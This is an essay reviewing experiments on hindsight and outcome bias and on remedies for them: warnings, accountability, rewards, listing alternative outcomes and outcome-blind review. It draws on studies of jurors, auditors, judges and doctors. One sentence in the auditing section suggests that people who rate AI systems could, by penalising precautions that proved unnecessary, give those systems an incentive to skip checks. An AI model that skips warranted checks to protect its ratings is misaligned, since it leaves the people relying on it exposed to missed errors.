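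In *I Knew It All Along*, the law professor Conklin (2022) argues that instructions to jurors usually fail because they come too late, after the jurors have learned the result. He recruited 132 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave each one of two cases. In one, a speaker at a political rally urged the crowd to "use any means necessary", and people who had attended killed two congressmen the next day. In the other, a student with a mask and a fake gun jumped out at his roommate as a prank, and the roommate's grandfather had a heart attack.

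Half of the participants first read that people overestimate the likelihood of something when they know that it happened, along with an instruction to view the facts as somebody who did not know the outcome. These participants put the likelihood that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the other half (*p* = 0.007).

Conklin calls the prompt highly effective, but he had no foresight group, so we cannot know how much of the 56.0% was bias. If people who did not know about the injuries would have said 28%, the prompt removed half of the bias. If they would have said 50%, it made people underestimate the likelihood by 8 points. People who read that others tend to overestimate may simply choose a lower number.

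### Does the difference lie in timing, wording or the comparison group?

| Study | People | When the instruction came | Had the comparison group also been asked to set the result aside? | Average without the result, with it, and with it plus the instruction | Share of bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischhoff, warning | 109 | Before the answers | Yes | Probability of the correct answer: 52.6%, 62.2%, 63.1% | −9% |
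| Kamin and Rachlinski | 76 | After news of the flood, before and after the witnesses | Yes | Students who wanted the operator or found the city liable: 24.0%, 57.7%, 56.0% | 5% |
| Weber and colleagues, students | 52 | With the result | No | Risk rating: 57.35, 78.47, 63.94 | 69% |
| Weber and colleagues, professionals | 49 | With the result | No | Risk rating: 44.64, 49.73, 45.23 | Unclear, because the bias was not significant |
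| Conklin | 132 | Before the facts | No | Likelihood of injury: not measured, 56.0%, 41.9% | Unknown |

Timing does not explain the difference well. Fischhoff's volunteers also read their warning before they saw any answers, and it did not help. Conklin did not give anyone the same prompt after the facts, so he cannot attribute its effect to timing.

The comparison group's instructions seem to matter more. Fischhoff asked all his volunteers to answer as they would have without knowing the answer, and the judge in the flood case told both groups of jurors to use only what was known when the city decided. These studies tested whether a warning adds anything to such a request, and it did not. Weber and colleagues did not ask their comparison group to ignore the new offence, and Conklin asked for an estimate "based on the facts presented", which included the injury. Some people in these groups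 may reasonably have thought they were supposed to use the result. An instruction that corrects this misunderstanding will appear to work even if it does not reduce hindsight bias.

The students in the Swiss experiment fit this explanation. After reading the instruction, they still rated the risk 6.6 points higher than the students who did not know about the offence, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. This is close to the average of .39 that Guilbault and colleagues found across the literature, where many participants had also been asked to disregard the result. The instruction may have reduced an unusually large hindsight bias to an ordinary size. However, a simple request reduced the gap by only about 15% in Fischhoff's first experiments on the Gurka war, which suggests that such requests do not usually help this much.

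The wording of the instruction may also matter. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (Clarkson, Emby and Watt, 2002) compared two instructions for jurors in a lawsuit against an auditor. Jurors in these cases already know that the audit missed a problem. The weaker instruction defined hindsight bias, explained that people use outcome information without realising it, and mentioned that researchers had found the bias in jurors evaluating auditors. It did not reduce the bias.

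The stronger instruction contained the same text and then applied it to the case. It explained that jurors have to decide afterwards whether the auditor took proper care, and that they know things the auditor could not have known, for example that a recession would deepen, the company would fail to find new financing or someone would sue it. It ended by calling the use of such information "inappropriate and unfair". This version worked, but it differs from the weaker one in several ways, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether jurors responded to the list of facts, the explanation of their task or the appeal to fairness.

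A 2006 patent experiment by Mandel suggests that telling people exactly what to ignore is not enough. Mock jurors had to decide whether an invention had been obvious, and Mandel told them not to consider the inventor's solution or even the fact that the inventor had found one. The instruction gave no reason for ignoring this information, and it did not reduce the bias.

Giving judges a reason to ignore the result could matter if people use the result on purpose. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, asked people to estimate how others would answer a question and found that about 70% thought knowing the correct answer would make their estimates more accurate. In another experiment, they asked people whether they would use the correct answer if they had it, then gave it to some at random. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias.

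Dietvorst and Simonsohn then used a murder trial in which the strongest evidence was a recorded phone call in which the defendant confessed. Earlier research had shown that mock jurors will often ignore such a recording if the judge says it is unreliable, but are less willing to if the judge says the police recorded it without a warrant. In a study of 571 people, guilty votes fell when the judge also explained what would happen if courts allowed searches without warrants. The jurors could apparently disregard the confession once they accepted a reason to.

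This does not prove that people can always ignore what they know. A juror can leave out an unlawful recording because it is a separate piece of evidence, but knowing that a bridge flooded may change how she reads all the other evidence. People who said they would use the correct answer may also differ in other ways from those who said they would not. Intention alone does not easily explain Fischhoff's results, since he asked people directly to avoid the bias and told them how. Still, a reviewer who thinks the result is good evidence about the decision has no motive to set it aside, and a definition of hindsight bias does not give her one. An instruction is more likely to help if it lists what the decision maker could not have known and explains why using that information would be unfair. Any test of the instruction should also include a foresight group that reads it, because an appeal to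 fairness might make everybody more lenient.

### Could training do what a warning cannot?

A warning takes a minute to read and gives people no practice in applying it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested a video game in which players look for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out certain biases. After each level, the game explains the biases, shows players how biased their own choices were, and gives them practice problems. Most of the training that bears on decisions concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

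The players were graduate students at the business school HEC Paris, who spent 80 to 100 minutes on the game. Before or after playing, they also solved a case in one of their courses, without being told that the two were connected. They had to decide whether a racing team should compete in cold weather despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and students who compared the races with engine failures to those without could see that withdrawing was the better choice. Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had.

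The benefit did not clearly fade with time. Among students who had played up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played about six or seven weeks earlier, but the difference was not significant. The students chose their own training sessions, so the more careful ones might have signed up earlier. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and other measures, and when they compared only students who had played within a few days of the case.

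This is better evidence than most one-off training has produced, but it concerns a different bias. People can learn a simple rule to counter confirmation bias, which is to look for evidence that would prove them wrong. Hindsight bias has no equally simple rule, because a judge cannot tell from the case in front of her how much to lower her estimate. The direct evidence is also less encouraging. Weber and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Scurich and others in which specialised training did not reduce hindsight bias among lay adults. If the game works mainly because players see their own errors, as Sellier and colleagues suspect, similar training for hindsight bias would have to show people how far their judgments had moved, which would require a judgment made before they knew the result.

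## Does it help to make judges answer for their judgments?

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone else. Unlike a warning, which only tells people about a bias, accountability gives them something to lose if they fall for it. They may work harder on the evidence and look for faults in their own reasoning before anyone else does. They may also try to please the person they answer to.

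The effect of accountability seems to depend on whether people know the opinion of the person they answer to. *Making Raters More Accountable for Their Performance Ratings* (1993), a study from Virginia Tech, summarises earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. People who knew their audience's opinion moved towards it, and sometimes justified decisions they had already made, while people who did not know it thought more carefully. If a director already says an accident was easy to foresee, a reviewer who has to defend her report to him might therefore show more hindsight bias than one who answers to nobody.

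*Do the Right Thing* reports something similar among professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information. Hall's (2015) review of accountability research links accountability to flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping.

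### Errors of effort and errors of knowledge

Extra effort can correct only the mistakes that come from too little effort. Jane Kennedy, an accounting researcher, built a theory on this idea in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (Kennedy, 1993). The biases she calls strategic arise because people give up some accuracy to save time or effort. Accountability makes accuracy more valuable to them, so it should reduce these biases. The biases she calls data-related arise from how people use the information they have. Accountability does not change what people know or remember, so it should do little about these.

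Kennedy tested a strategic bias, recency, and a data-related bias, the "curse of knowledge". Recency is the tendency to give too much weight to the latest evidence, and auditors can correct it by going back over the earlier evidence. The curse of knowledge is the inability to disregard what one already knows, including a result. Auditors can't correct it by rereading the file, because they still know that the company went bankrupt.

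Kennedy's results matched her predictions. Recency disappeared among MBA students who had to justify their judgments. Professional auditors did not show it at all, which she suggests may be because their job had already taught them to expect questions. The curse of knowledge persisted in both groups whether or not they had to justify themselves. In a 1995 paper, *Debiasing the Curse of Knowledge in Audit Judgment*, she reported it in two auditing tasks, deciding whether a company could stay in business and checking whether the figures in its accounts were plausible. In a third experiment, the bias disappeared when people explained why a particular outcome might not occur.

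The failure of accountability among auditors is weak evidence on its own, because auditors always expect questions and may hardly notice one more demand to justify themselves. The students' results are more informative, because accountability changed how they handled recency but did not help them ignore what they knew. Still, Kennedy tested only one bias of each kind, and recency and the curse of knowledge may differ in ways unrelated to effort.

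Experience may reduce the bias even where effort does not. In *Debiasing the Curse of Knowledge and Audit Judgement*, Reeve, Holmes and colleagues (2001) asked auditors in the Sydney office of a large accounting firm to evaluate a client's internal controls. Those with relevant experience showed less bias. This fits Kennedy's theory, because experience, unlike accountability, adds to what a person knows.

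### Paying people to remember accurately

Money is another way to make people try harder. Kamin and Rachlinski list rewards for unbiased answers among the remedies that had failed, along with urging people to try harder and making the task more personally relevant. For rewards, they cite an experiment by Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), *Hindsight bias: An interaction of automatic and motivational factors?*, but its results were mixed.

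Hell and colleagues asked biology students at the University of Constance 88 questions with numerical answers, such as the length of a hundred-mark note. For half of the questions, the students also briefly explained their estimates. They saw the correct answers to 44 questions straight away and to the other 44 a week later, then tried to recall their original estimates. Of the 59 students with usable data, 28 read at this point that the three with the most accurate recall would each receive 25 marks on top of the 18 that everybody earned. The other 31 did not know about the prize.

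For each question, Hell and colleagues measured how far the student's memory had moved towards the correct answer:

hindsight bias = (original estimate − recalled estimate) ÷ (original estimate − correct answer)

Suppose a student first estimates that the note is 15 cm long, learns that it is 15.9 cm, and later remembers having estimated 15.3 cm. Her memory has moved a third of the way to the true length, so the bias is 33%.

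Across all the questions, the prize made no significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.12), but it did seem to matter for estimates that students had not explained in writing. For those estimates, the bias averaged 17% among students who did not know about the prize and 12% in the two groups together, which implies about 7% among those who knew. On those figures, the prize removed about 59% of the bias, though the estimate is rough because there were so few students. When students had written down reasons, the bias averaged only 3%, and the prize had no further effect.

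Hell and colleagues explain this pattern by the strength of the memory. A student who has given a reason for her estimate can recall the estimate without special effort. Without a reason the memory is weaker, but she can often recover it if she has an incentive to try. Their theory also explains why payment would do less for somebody reviewing another person's decision, since she made no estimate before the result and has nothing to recover. Fischhoff's volunteers had made no earlier estimate either, and urging them to concentrate barely helped.

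### Answering for the method or for the result

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a judgment, and outcome accountability means having to answer for how it turned out. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces biases, has no effect or makes them worse. Much of the laboratory research favours process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite experiments in which it made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project. They also cite Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), who found that it brought people's probability judgments closer to how often events happened. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argued that outcome accountability gives people an incentive without telling them how to succeed, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

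*The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgments in simple tasks, where people can weigh each clue separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Judging whether a decision was reasonable is usually closer to the complex kind.

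Accountability does not reliably improve judgment even in simpler tasks. *Justifying the Judgment Process Affects Neither Judgment Accuracy nor Strategy Use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports two experiments in which people learned to predict a number from several clues and sometimes had to justify their answers. Having to justify their answers made people less confident, but no more accurate and no more likely to use a different method. Lower confidence might help a reviewer who is too sure that an accident was foreseeable, but it would not necessarily make the reviewer's estimate more accurate.

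Patil and colleagues add that laboratory experiments may overstate the benefits of process accountability. Participants usually do not know what their evaluators regard as a good method, so they prepare for any objection, which makes them think more broadly. Employees often do know the approved method, and can defend a bad judgment by showing that they followed it. Participants under process accountability may also have been treated with more respect, since they often expected an interview about their reasoning, while some of those under outcome accountability received only a bonus for good results. Patil and colleagues think that small changes in wording could matter for the same reason, such as whether people are asked to "defend your views" or to help the evaluator understand them.

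The largest test favours outcome accountability. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to four groups in a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. Over ten months, participants answered up to 137 questions about the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. One group had no accountability. The second was accountable for how well they followed a set of guidelines for good forecasting, the third for their accuracy, and the fourth for both. The third group had received the same guidelines as the second.

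The accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others, and those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method (process accountability). The difference grew over time. The process group shared their knowledge more effectively, which helped other people improve. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and better at sharing than the accuracy group. Chang and colleagues caution that critics could always blame the process group's lower accuracy on a weak version of process accountability, such as one with overly vague guidelines.

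Outcome accountability suits a tournament because luck matters less over many questions. If one forecaster answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and another answers 60% correctly, the better forecaster comes out ahead on a single question 28% of the time and behind 18% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Over 137 independent questions, the better forecaster comes out ahead about 95% of the time. Luck matters more when a surgeon is judged on the outcome of one operation.

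Outcome accountability is also hard to apply to people who review decisions. A forecast of a missile test can eventually be checked, but no later event shows whether a reviewer was right to call a surgeon careless. Reviewers can therefore be held accountable for little except their method. Process accountability had the weaker record in this tournament, and it has no clear benefit for complex judgments.

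### The penalty for a check that finds nothing

Auditors are often held accountable for outcomes. According to *An Accountability Framework for Financial Statement Auditors*, their regulators rely mostly on penalties, which they base mainly on how audits turn out. Supervisors in audit firms also judge their staff by results, even when a result depends on facts the staff could not have known.

Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart showed this in 2016 with 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* with 89 seniors from two other samples at large firms. Each senior evaluated Sam, a fictional junior auditor auditing a manufacturing company. Sam notices that one division's revenue has grown by about 7% while its workforce and production space have shrunk by about 20%. He does extra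 tests, which put him well over his time budget, and learns that the division has moved some work overseas. In one version, the accounts turn out to be correct. In the other, the division has been recording revenue too early.

Sam saw the same warning sign and responded the same way in both versions. On a scale from −5 (below expectations) to 5 (above expectations), the seniors gave him 3.26 on average if he found an error and 1.65 if he did not, a gap of almost one standard deviation. Both ratings are above the midpoint, "met expectations", so the seniors still treated the fruitless check as a success, though a much smaller one. As in Baron and Hershey's medical cases, no group rated him without knowing the result, so part of the gap may be extra credit for finding the error.

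When Sam found no error, the seniors saw less benefit in his investigation and were more likely to call the hours "lost time" than a normal cost of the audit. Those who saw the hours as lost time gave him lower ratings.

Attempts to close this gap have mostly failed. In the 2016 experiment, it remained when Sam had consulted his supervisor more, and when the client's audit committee gave the auditors more support. Brazel and colleagues then added a note to the budget file for half of the seniors. It described the mismatch in the figures, cited the auditing standards that called for extra work, and listed what Sam had done. The gap was 1.68 points with the note and 1.54 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The note may have made seniors who read of a fruitless check more willing to see the hours as a normal cost, but the evidence is weak and their ratings of Sam did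 not improve. About a fifth of the seniors later misremembered whether they had seen the note, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Brazel and colleagues expected the note to work because they classified the bias as data-related under Kennedy's theory and thought supervisors needed better information. They now suggest that the bias may be effort-related, in which case making supervisors accountable for their ratings could help. Nobody has shown this for the case of Sam. Reclassifying the bias also exposes a weakness in the theory, which predicts little if researchers can classify a bias only after seeing which remedies fail.

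The gap in ratings gives junior auditors a reason to ignore warning signs. Suppose that an auditor expects the ratings Sam received, and that she would get 2.5 for ignoring the sign and staying within budget. The 2.5 is an invented figure, since Brazel and colleagues did not test that choice. If *p* is the chance of an error in the accounts, investigating brings the better rating on average when

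1.65 + 1.61*p* > 2.5

which means that *p* has to be above about 53%. She would do better to ignore a sign that had a 40% chance of revealing an error. If missed errors always came to light and earned her a −5, the threshold would fall to about 9%. The incentive to look away is therefore strongest where missed errors rarely surface, and people who rate AI systems could create the same incentive by marking down precautions that proved unnecessary.

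Rewarding careful checks even when they find nothing can backfire. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism? It Depends* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2021) reports three experiments in which auditors who received such a reward became less sensitive to later warning signs and less willing to report serious ones to their managers. An earlier version of the paper notes that supervisors typically do not reward these checks, so auditors saw the reward as luck they could not count on. Having done better than they expected, they avoided the risk of another costly investigation.

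Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that auditors did become less averse to risk and more sceptical when the same supervisor rewarded them consistently. To be that consistent, a supervisor has to judge each check by the warning sign that prompted it. Sam's evaluators all knew about that warning sign and still gave him a lower rating when he found nothing.

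## Does it help to ask how things could have turned out differently?

Warnings and accountability leave judges to work out for themselves how to set the known result aside, while consider-the-opposite gives them specific steps to follow. The judge first states the known result, then writes down reasons why each of the other possible results might have happened. Finally, she estimates how likely each result was, based on the evidence that existed beforehand.

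An engineer who knows that a pump seal failed, for instance, would first write down reasons it might have held. The seal may have passed a pressure test a month earlier, or most seals of that type may last three years. Such facts would have been on file before the failure, but they are easy to overlook once the seal has burst.

The idea goes back to Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 experiments, in which people read about scientific studies. Those who knew a study's result found it less surprising, and thought it more likely to be repeated, than those who considered it only as a possibility. When people who knew the result were asked to explain how the study could have come out the opposite way, the bias shrank but did not disappear, according to a summary in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023).

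Two later papers developed the method outside hindsight research. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. Some first had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both answers and rate each one's strength. Doing so made their confidence more accurate. In a second experiment, only reasons against the chosen answer helped.

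The name "considering the opposite" comes from a 1984 paper by Lord, Lepper and Preston. They describe the underlying mistake as a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with what one currently believes, and credit Francis Bacon with noticing it. They tested the method on how people read new evidence about social issues and how they check their impressions of someone's personality. In both cases, asking people to consider the opposite corrected the bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible.

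### Why writing reasons should work

Once people know a result, they tend to neglect the facts that do not fit it. Telling them to ignore the result does not bring those facts back to mind, but having them search for reasons why something else might have happened can.

Explaining a result also makes it more believable, so making a case for a different result may help a judge who has already accepted one explanation. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Anderson and others, in which participants explained data showing either that taking risks made people better firefighters or that it made them worse. They went on believing the conclusion they had explained even after learning that the data were fake. In a 1995 study, Wong gave people findings from research on teaching methods, reversing the real result for some of them, and found that the results seemed more obvious to people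 who also received an explanation. A reviewer who starts by reading a finished account of why an accident happened is therefore at a disadvantage.

If people come to believe whatever they explain, a judge who writes reasons for an unlikely result may also end up thinking it was more likely than the evidence suggested. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. In a second study, the effects of the number and the counter-arguments added together. If hindsight works in the same way, writing reasons offsets the bias without removing its cause, and would also shift the estimates of people who had no bias. An experiment therefore needs a foresight group that writes reasons too.

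### One reason for each diagnosis

In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's case history with three possible diagnoses. The foresight group estimated the probability of each diagnosis. Three hindsight groups were each told that a different diagnosis was correct, and said what probabilities they would have given if they had been making the original diagnosis. Other neuropsychologists, some told a correct diagnosis and some not, did the same but first wrote one reason why each of the three diagnoses might be right.

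Fewer of the judges who knew the outcome showed hindsight bias when they had written reasons. The participants were professionals judging a case in their own field, and the task required only three short reasons. The setup also resembles real situations, such as when a doctor giving a second opinion already knows the first.

Arkes and colleagues counted how many people showed the bias, but that count does not convert directly into the share of bias removed. Suppose a judge counts as biased if her estimate is above the foresight group's average. About half of a group with no bias would then count as biased. With a bias of .39 standard deviations, the average in the literature, about 65% would, and a remedy that removed half of the bias would lower this only to about 58%. A small fall in the count can therefore reflect a large reduction in the bias. The paper's title still overstates the result,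 because it describes a lower frequency of bias as elimination. Later researchers cite the experiment as one in which the method reduced the bias without removing it.

The method also worked in one of Kennedy's auditing experiments, although accountability had not. In *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, a master's thesis surveying the remedies, Gordon (2014) calls listing alternatives the most consistently successful of those that aim to change how people think about the case.

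### Two reasons or ten

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) tested whether listing more reasons for other results reduces the bias further. The study used 56 students and a version of Fischhoff's passage on the Gurka war. Twenty students read it without an ending and estimated the chance that one of the two sides would win. The others read that either the British or the Gurkas had won, listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, and then estimated the probability of that other ending.

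The second experiment, with 79 students, added a group that learned who had won but listed nothing. This time, everyone who knew the winner estimated how likely that side's victory would have seemed if they had not known.

| Group | Experiment 1: chance that the other side would have won | Experiment 2: chance of the reported victory | Share of bias removed in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know who won, listed nothing | 55.2% | 48.3% | Not applicable |
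| Knew who won, listed nothing | Not tested | 58.2% | 0% |
| Knew who won, listed two ways | 44.7% | 54.3% | 39% |
| Knew who won, listed ten ways | 24.1% | 68.0% | −99% |

In the second experiment, as in the first, students who did not know the winner estimated the probability that one named side had won. Asking students for ten ways the outcome could have been different roughly doubled the bias, from 9.9 points to 19.7. In the first experiment, students who had to list ten also gave the other side by far the lowest chance, although they had written the most about how it could have won.

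The benefit of asking for only two ways is much less certain. Sanna and colleagues treat it as a success because the students who listed two ways did not differ significantly from those who did not know the result. But they also did not differ significantly from those who knew the result and listed nothing. The estimated reduction in bias was 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from roughly a 5-point increase to a 13-point reduction, so listing two ways may have removed all of the bias or none. An experiment would need about 200 people in each group to detect a 3.9-point reduction reliably, and this one had about 20.

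Sanna and colleagues argue that the longer list did harm because it was hard to write. On a seven-point scale, the median difficulty rating was 6 for listing ten other endings and 3 for listing two. Students asked for ten managed an average of only 6.7 in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second. The difficulty may have led them to conclude that few other endings were possible.

Students who found the task harder also gave the reported victory a higher probability (a correlation of .78). This is limited evidence that the difficulty raised their estimates, because the longer list raised both and could have made them correlated even if neither caused the other. A better test is to give people another explanation for the difficulty. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and others, people who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people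 who had to recall six. When they could blame the difficulty on distracting music, those who recalled 12 examples rated themselves as more assertive. Roese and Vohs reported that a long list likewise stops increasing hindsight bias when people can blame the difficulty on the lighting.

Hindsight bias can also shrink when thinking about the outcome feels difficult. According to *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, a later review, the bias may even reverse when people find it hard to bring the actual result to mind. Making a reviewer struggle to explain why an accident happened might therefore reduce her bias as much as letting her easily explain why it might not have happened.

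What the students wrote may have mattered as well. One of them wrote, "If the army was reinforced with more fighters they could have won." This changes the facts by giving the losing side more men, and it also explains why that side lost. Thoughts of this kind can strengthen hindsight bias. Sanna and colleagues had asked how the losing side "could have won", which invites people to change the facts. If they had asked what in the passage pointed to the other ending, a student might have mentioned that the Gurkas were fighting on ground that suited them, which was evidence at the time. No group in either experiment was asked that question, so it is not clear how much of the harm came from the difficulty and how much from the content.

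The two experiments are also small and come from one research team. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another researcher questioned data in some of his later work, and journals retracted several of those papers. The 2002 paper was not among them, but its results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

### Which alternatives are easy to imagine?

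A different research group, Hirt and others (2004, summarised by Munnich and colleagues), found some support for the role of difficulty. They asked people about the likely winner of a division in the American professional basketball league. Considering another possible winner reduced people's bias towards the result they had focused on if that alternative was easy to imagine, such as another strong team. Considering a weak team did not have the same effect. Only people who enjoy thinking hard benefited. The judgments were about a future result rather than a known one, but the experiment suggests that the choice of alternative matters, as well as the number of reasons.

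Munnich and colleagues tested hindsight bias in two experiments that used four real psychological studies, including one on whether early exposure to television delays language. For each study, one group explained why a particular result might occur, without knowing that it was the real one. A second group read the real result and explained it. A third read both the result and a ready-made explanation. Everyone then gave a reason for the opposite result and rated how hard this had been, how surprising the real result was, and how likely it was to occur again if researchers repeated the study.

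The researchers expected people who knew the result to find the opposite harder to explain, and so to be less surprised by the real result. Neither happened consistently. Among 112 online workers, those who did not know the results found the opposite harder to explain in most cases. They were also the most surprised by all four results, but the difference was clearly significant for only one. Among 166 psychology students, surprise did not differ significantly for any of the four. Across both experiments, only two of the 16 comparisons of surprise or likelihood were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

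Munnich and colleagues suggest that explaining the opposite result straight after the real one removed the bias for everyone. That would fit Slovic and Fischhoff's finding, but the experiments cannot confirm it because every group explained the opposite result. The four studies may instead have been poorly suited to showing hindsight bias. Among the online workers, participants who read a result and explained it themselves wrote the shortest explanations of the opposite result, so some may have put little effort into them.

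### Why judges did better with a different list

Professional judges do not seem to benefit from listing alternative outcomes. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1997), in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*, tested two remedies on 157 US state judges. The judges evaluated an auditor being sued by a company that had bought another business. The company claimed that the auditor should have foreseen the business's poor prospects. Judges who knew about the bad outcome rated the auditor's work less favourably than those who did not.

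Gordon describes both remedies. Listing alternative outcomes did not help the judges. Other judges listed all the people who would have been harmed if the auditor had made the opposite assessment and been wrong. Their ratings were significantly more favourable than those of judges who knew the outcome and received no help, and essentially the same as those of judges who did not know it. This remedy therefore removed about 100% of the bias.

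The second list shows judges that the auditor could have made two different mistakes. If he was too optimistic about a business that later did badly, the buyer lost money. If he had been too pessimistic about a sound business, its owners, employees and lenders might have suffered instead. Let *p* be the chance that the business does badly, *M* the harm from failing to warn about a bad business, and *F* the harm from a false warning about a sound one. A warning does less harm on average than staying silent when

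*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means that *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

A judge who thinks only about the buyer treats *F* as zero, and so concludes that the auditor should have warned about any risk at all. If the two harms are in fact equal, the threshold is 50%. A judge who would have put the risk at 20% without knowing the outcome, but puts it at 30% knowing it, would then find that the auditor acted reasonably. Her estimate is still 10 points too high, but the error does not change her verdict.

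Anderson and colleagues did not ask the judges for probabilities, so it is unclear whether the list changed their estimates or only their view of the auditor's responsibilities. Gordon suggests it could have done both, because imagining the other mistake recreates the auditor's dilemma. She also thinks this might work better than listing other outcomes, because the alternatives to a bad outcome are usually good (a year without a bankruptcy, for example) and people react more strongly to bad news.

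A less favourable explanation of the result is that thinking about the harm from false warnings might make any judge more lenient, even one who doesn't know the outcome. That leniency could cancel out the effect of knowing the outcome in this case, making the ratings look unbiased, but lead judges to excuse a careless auditor in another. A group of judges who listed the same people without knowing the outcome would have settled this.

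Nobody knows why the ordinary list failed. Anderson and colleagues speculate that judges are so used to reasoning about events after the fact that they resist hypothetical alternatives. Gordon suggests that this experience might even make hindsight bias worse, since judges almost never find out whether their view of the past was right. But 杜 and 林 found in *法官對審計品質之評估*, a Taiwanese study of how judges assess audit quality, that judges showed hindsight bias, though less with more working experience. The failure could also be due to chance, since it comes from a single experiment.

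### Does the habit carry over to new cases?

The method would be much more useful if people who had practised it went on to use it unprompted. In the basketball experiment, considering an alternative that was easy to imagine also made people's judgments about American football and television comedies less biased. Hirt and others took this as a sign that the exercise puts people in a frame of mind to imagine several possibilities. But the benefit carried over only for people who enjoy thinking, and the new judgments were part of the same study, so the effect may not last until the next case.

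Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues designed a stricter test in *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*. Participants read summaries of five psychological studies, each comparing two groups of people. Half of the participants learned how one group had performed, estimated the other group's performance, wrote down possible causes and then saw the answer. The rest saw both figures at the start and said what they would have estimated. A week later, everyone judged new studies without any prompt. The experiment tested whether participants would by then estimate better or think of more causes, and whether those who had seen their own errors would improve more. The published abstract reports no results.

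Practice with feedback alone did not reduce hindsight bias in two laboratory studies. In *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* (1996), Pohl and Hell had people recall their earlier estimates, showed them what they had actually said and then tested them again. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber had found the same in 1989, when people guessed the estimates of others who did not know the result. These were short tasks, and a longer course might do better, but they suggest that showing people how far their judgments have moved is not enough to correct the bias. Until someone shows that the habit of asking how things could have turned out differently lasts, an organisation should put the question on the form every time.

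### What to ask for

A form that asks how things could have turned out differently should require written reasons. The judge in the flood trial only asked jurors to think of alternatives, and this hardly helped them. The neuropsychologists, who benefited more, had each written three reasons. The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments differed in many other ways, but adding a few blank lines to a form is easy.

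The form should ask for only one or two reasons for each possible result, because asking for many can backfire. It should also name the results, since "How could this have gone differently?" invites people to imagine different facts, while "What in the file on 1 March suggested that the seal would hold?" directs them to the evidence. The alternatives have to be plausible. If nothing in the file suggested that the seal would hold, a reviewer may rightly conclude that the failure was foreseeable, and pressing her for more reasons would only produce bad ones.

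Reviewers who can't think of alternatives could look them up. Gordon suggests adapting a method that Kahneman and Tversky devised for predictions, in which people start from how similar cases usually turn out and then adjust for what is special about this one. If 6 of 40 similar seals failed within a year, the engineer has a starting estimate of 15% and 34 examples of seals that lasted the year. Gordon knows of no test of this method on hindsight bias, and a reviewer who knows that the seal failed might choose the cases that most resemble a failure. The method also needs good records and events that recur, so it would suit pump seals and surgery better than wars.

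A court can give jurors and expert witnesses a good form, but nobody instructs the judge. Gordon points out that the law would have to require judges to list, in their written decisions, the alternatives they had considered. No experiment has tested such a requirement.

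## Does it help to hide the result from reviewers?

Warnings, accountability and written reasons are meant to correct a judgment that knowing the result has already changed, and they may correct it too little or too much. Outcome-blind review prevents the change, because the reviewer gives her rating without knowing the result. This works even if she doesn't know how large her bias would have been or doesn't want to correct it.

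In an experiment, hiding the result removes all the bias by definition, because researchers measure bias against the foresight group, the reviewers who do not know the result. Comparing this group with reviewers who know the result measures how much an organisation could gain by hiding it. The comparison does not show whether real reviewers would remain unaware of the result, or what they would miss if they did. Researchers have measured the possible gain many times, but they have tested blind review in working institutions far less often.

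### The same care after different results

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues asked 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners to rate the care in four short case descriptions. For each case, the survey software randomly showed each doctor a good outcome, a seriously bad outcome or no outcome. In the abdominal pain case, for example, the bad outcome was a burst appendix. The researchers did not reveal in the invitation what they were testing.

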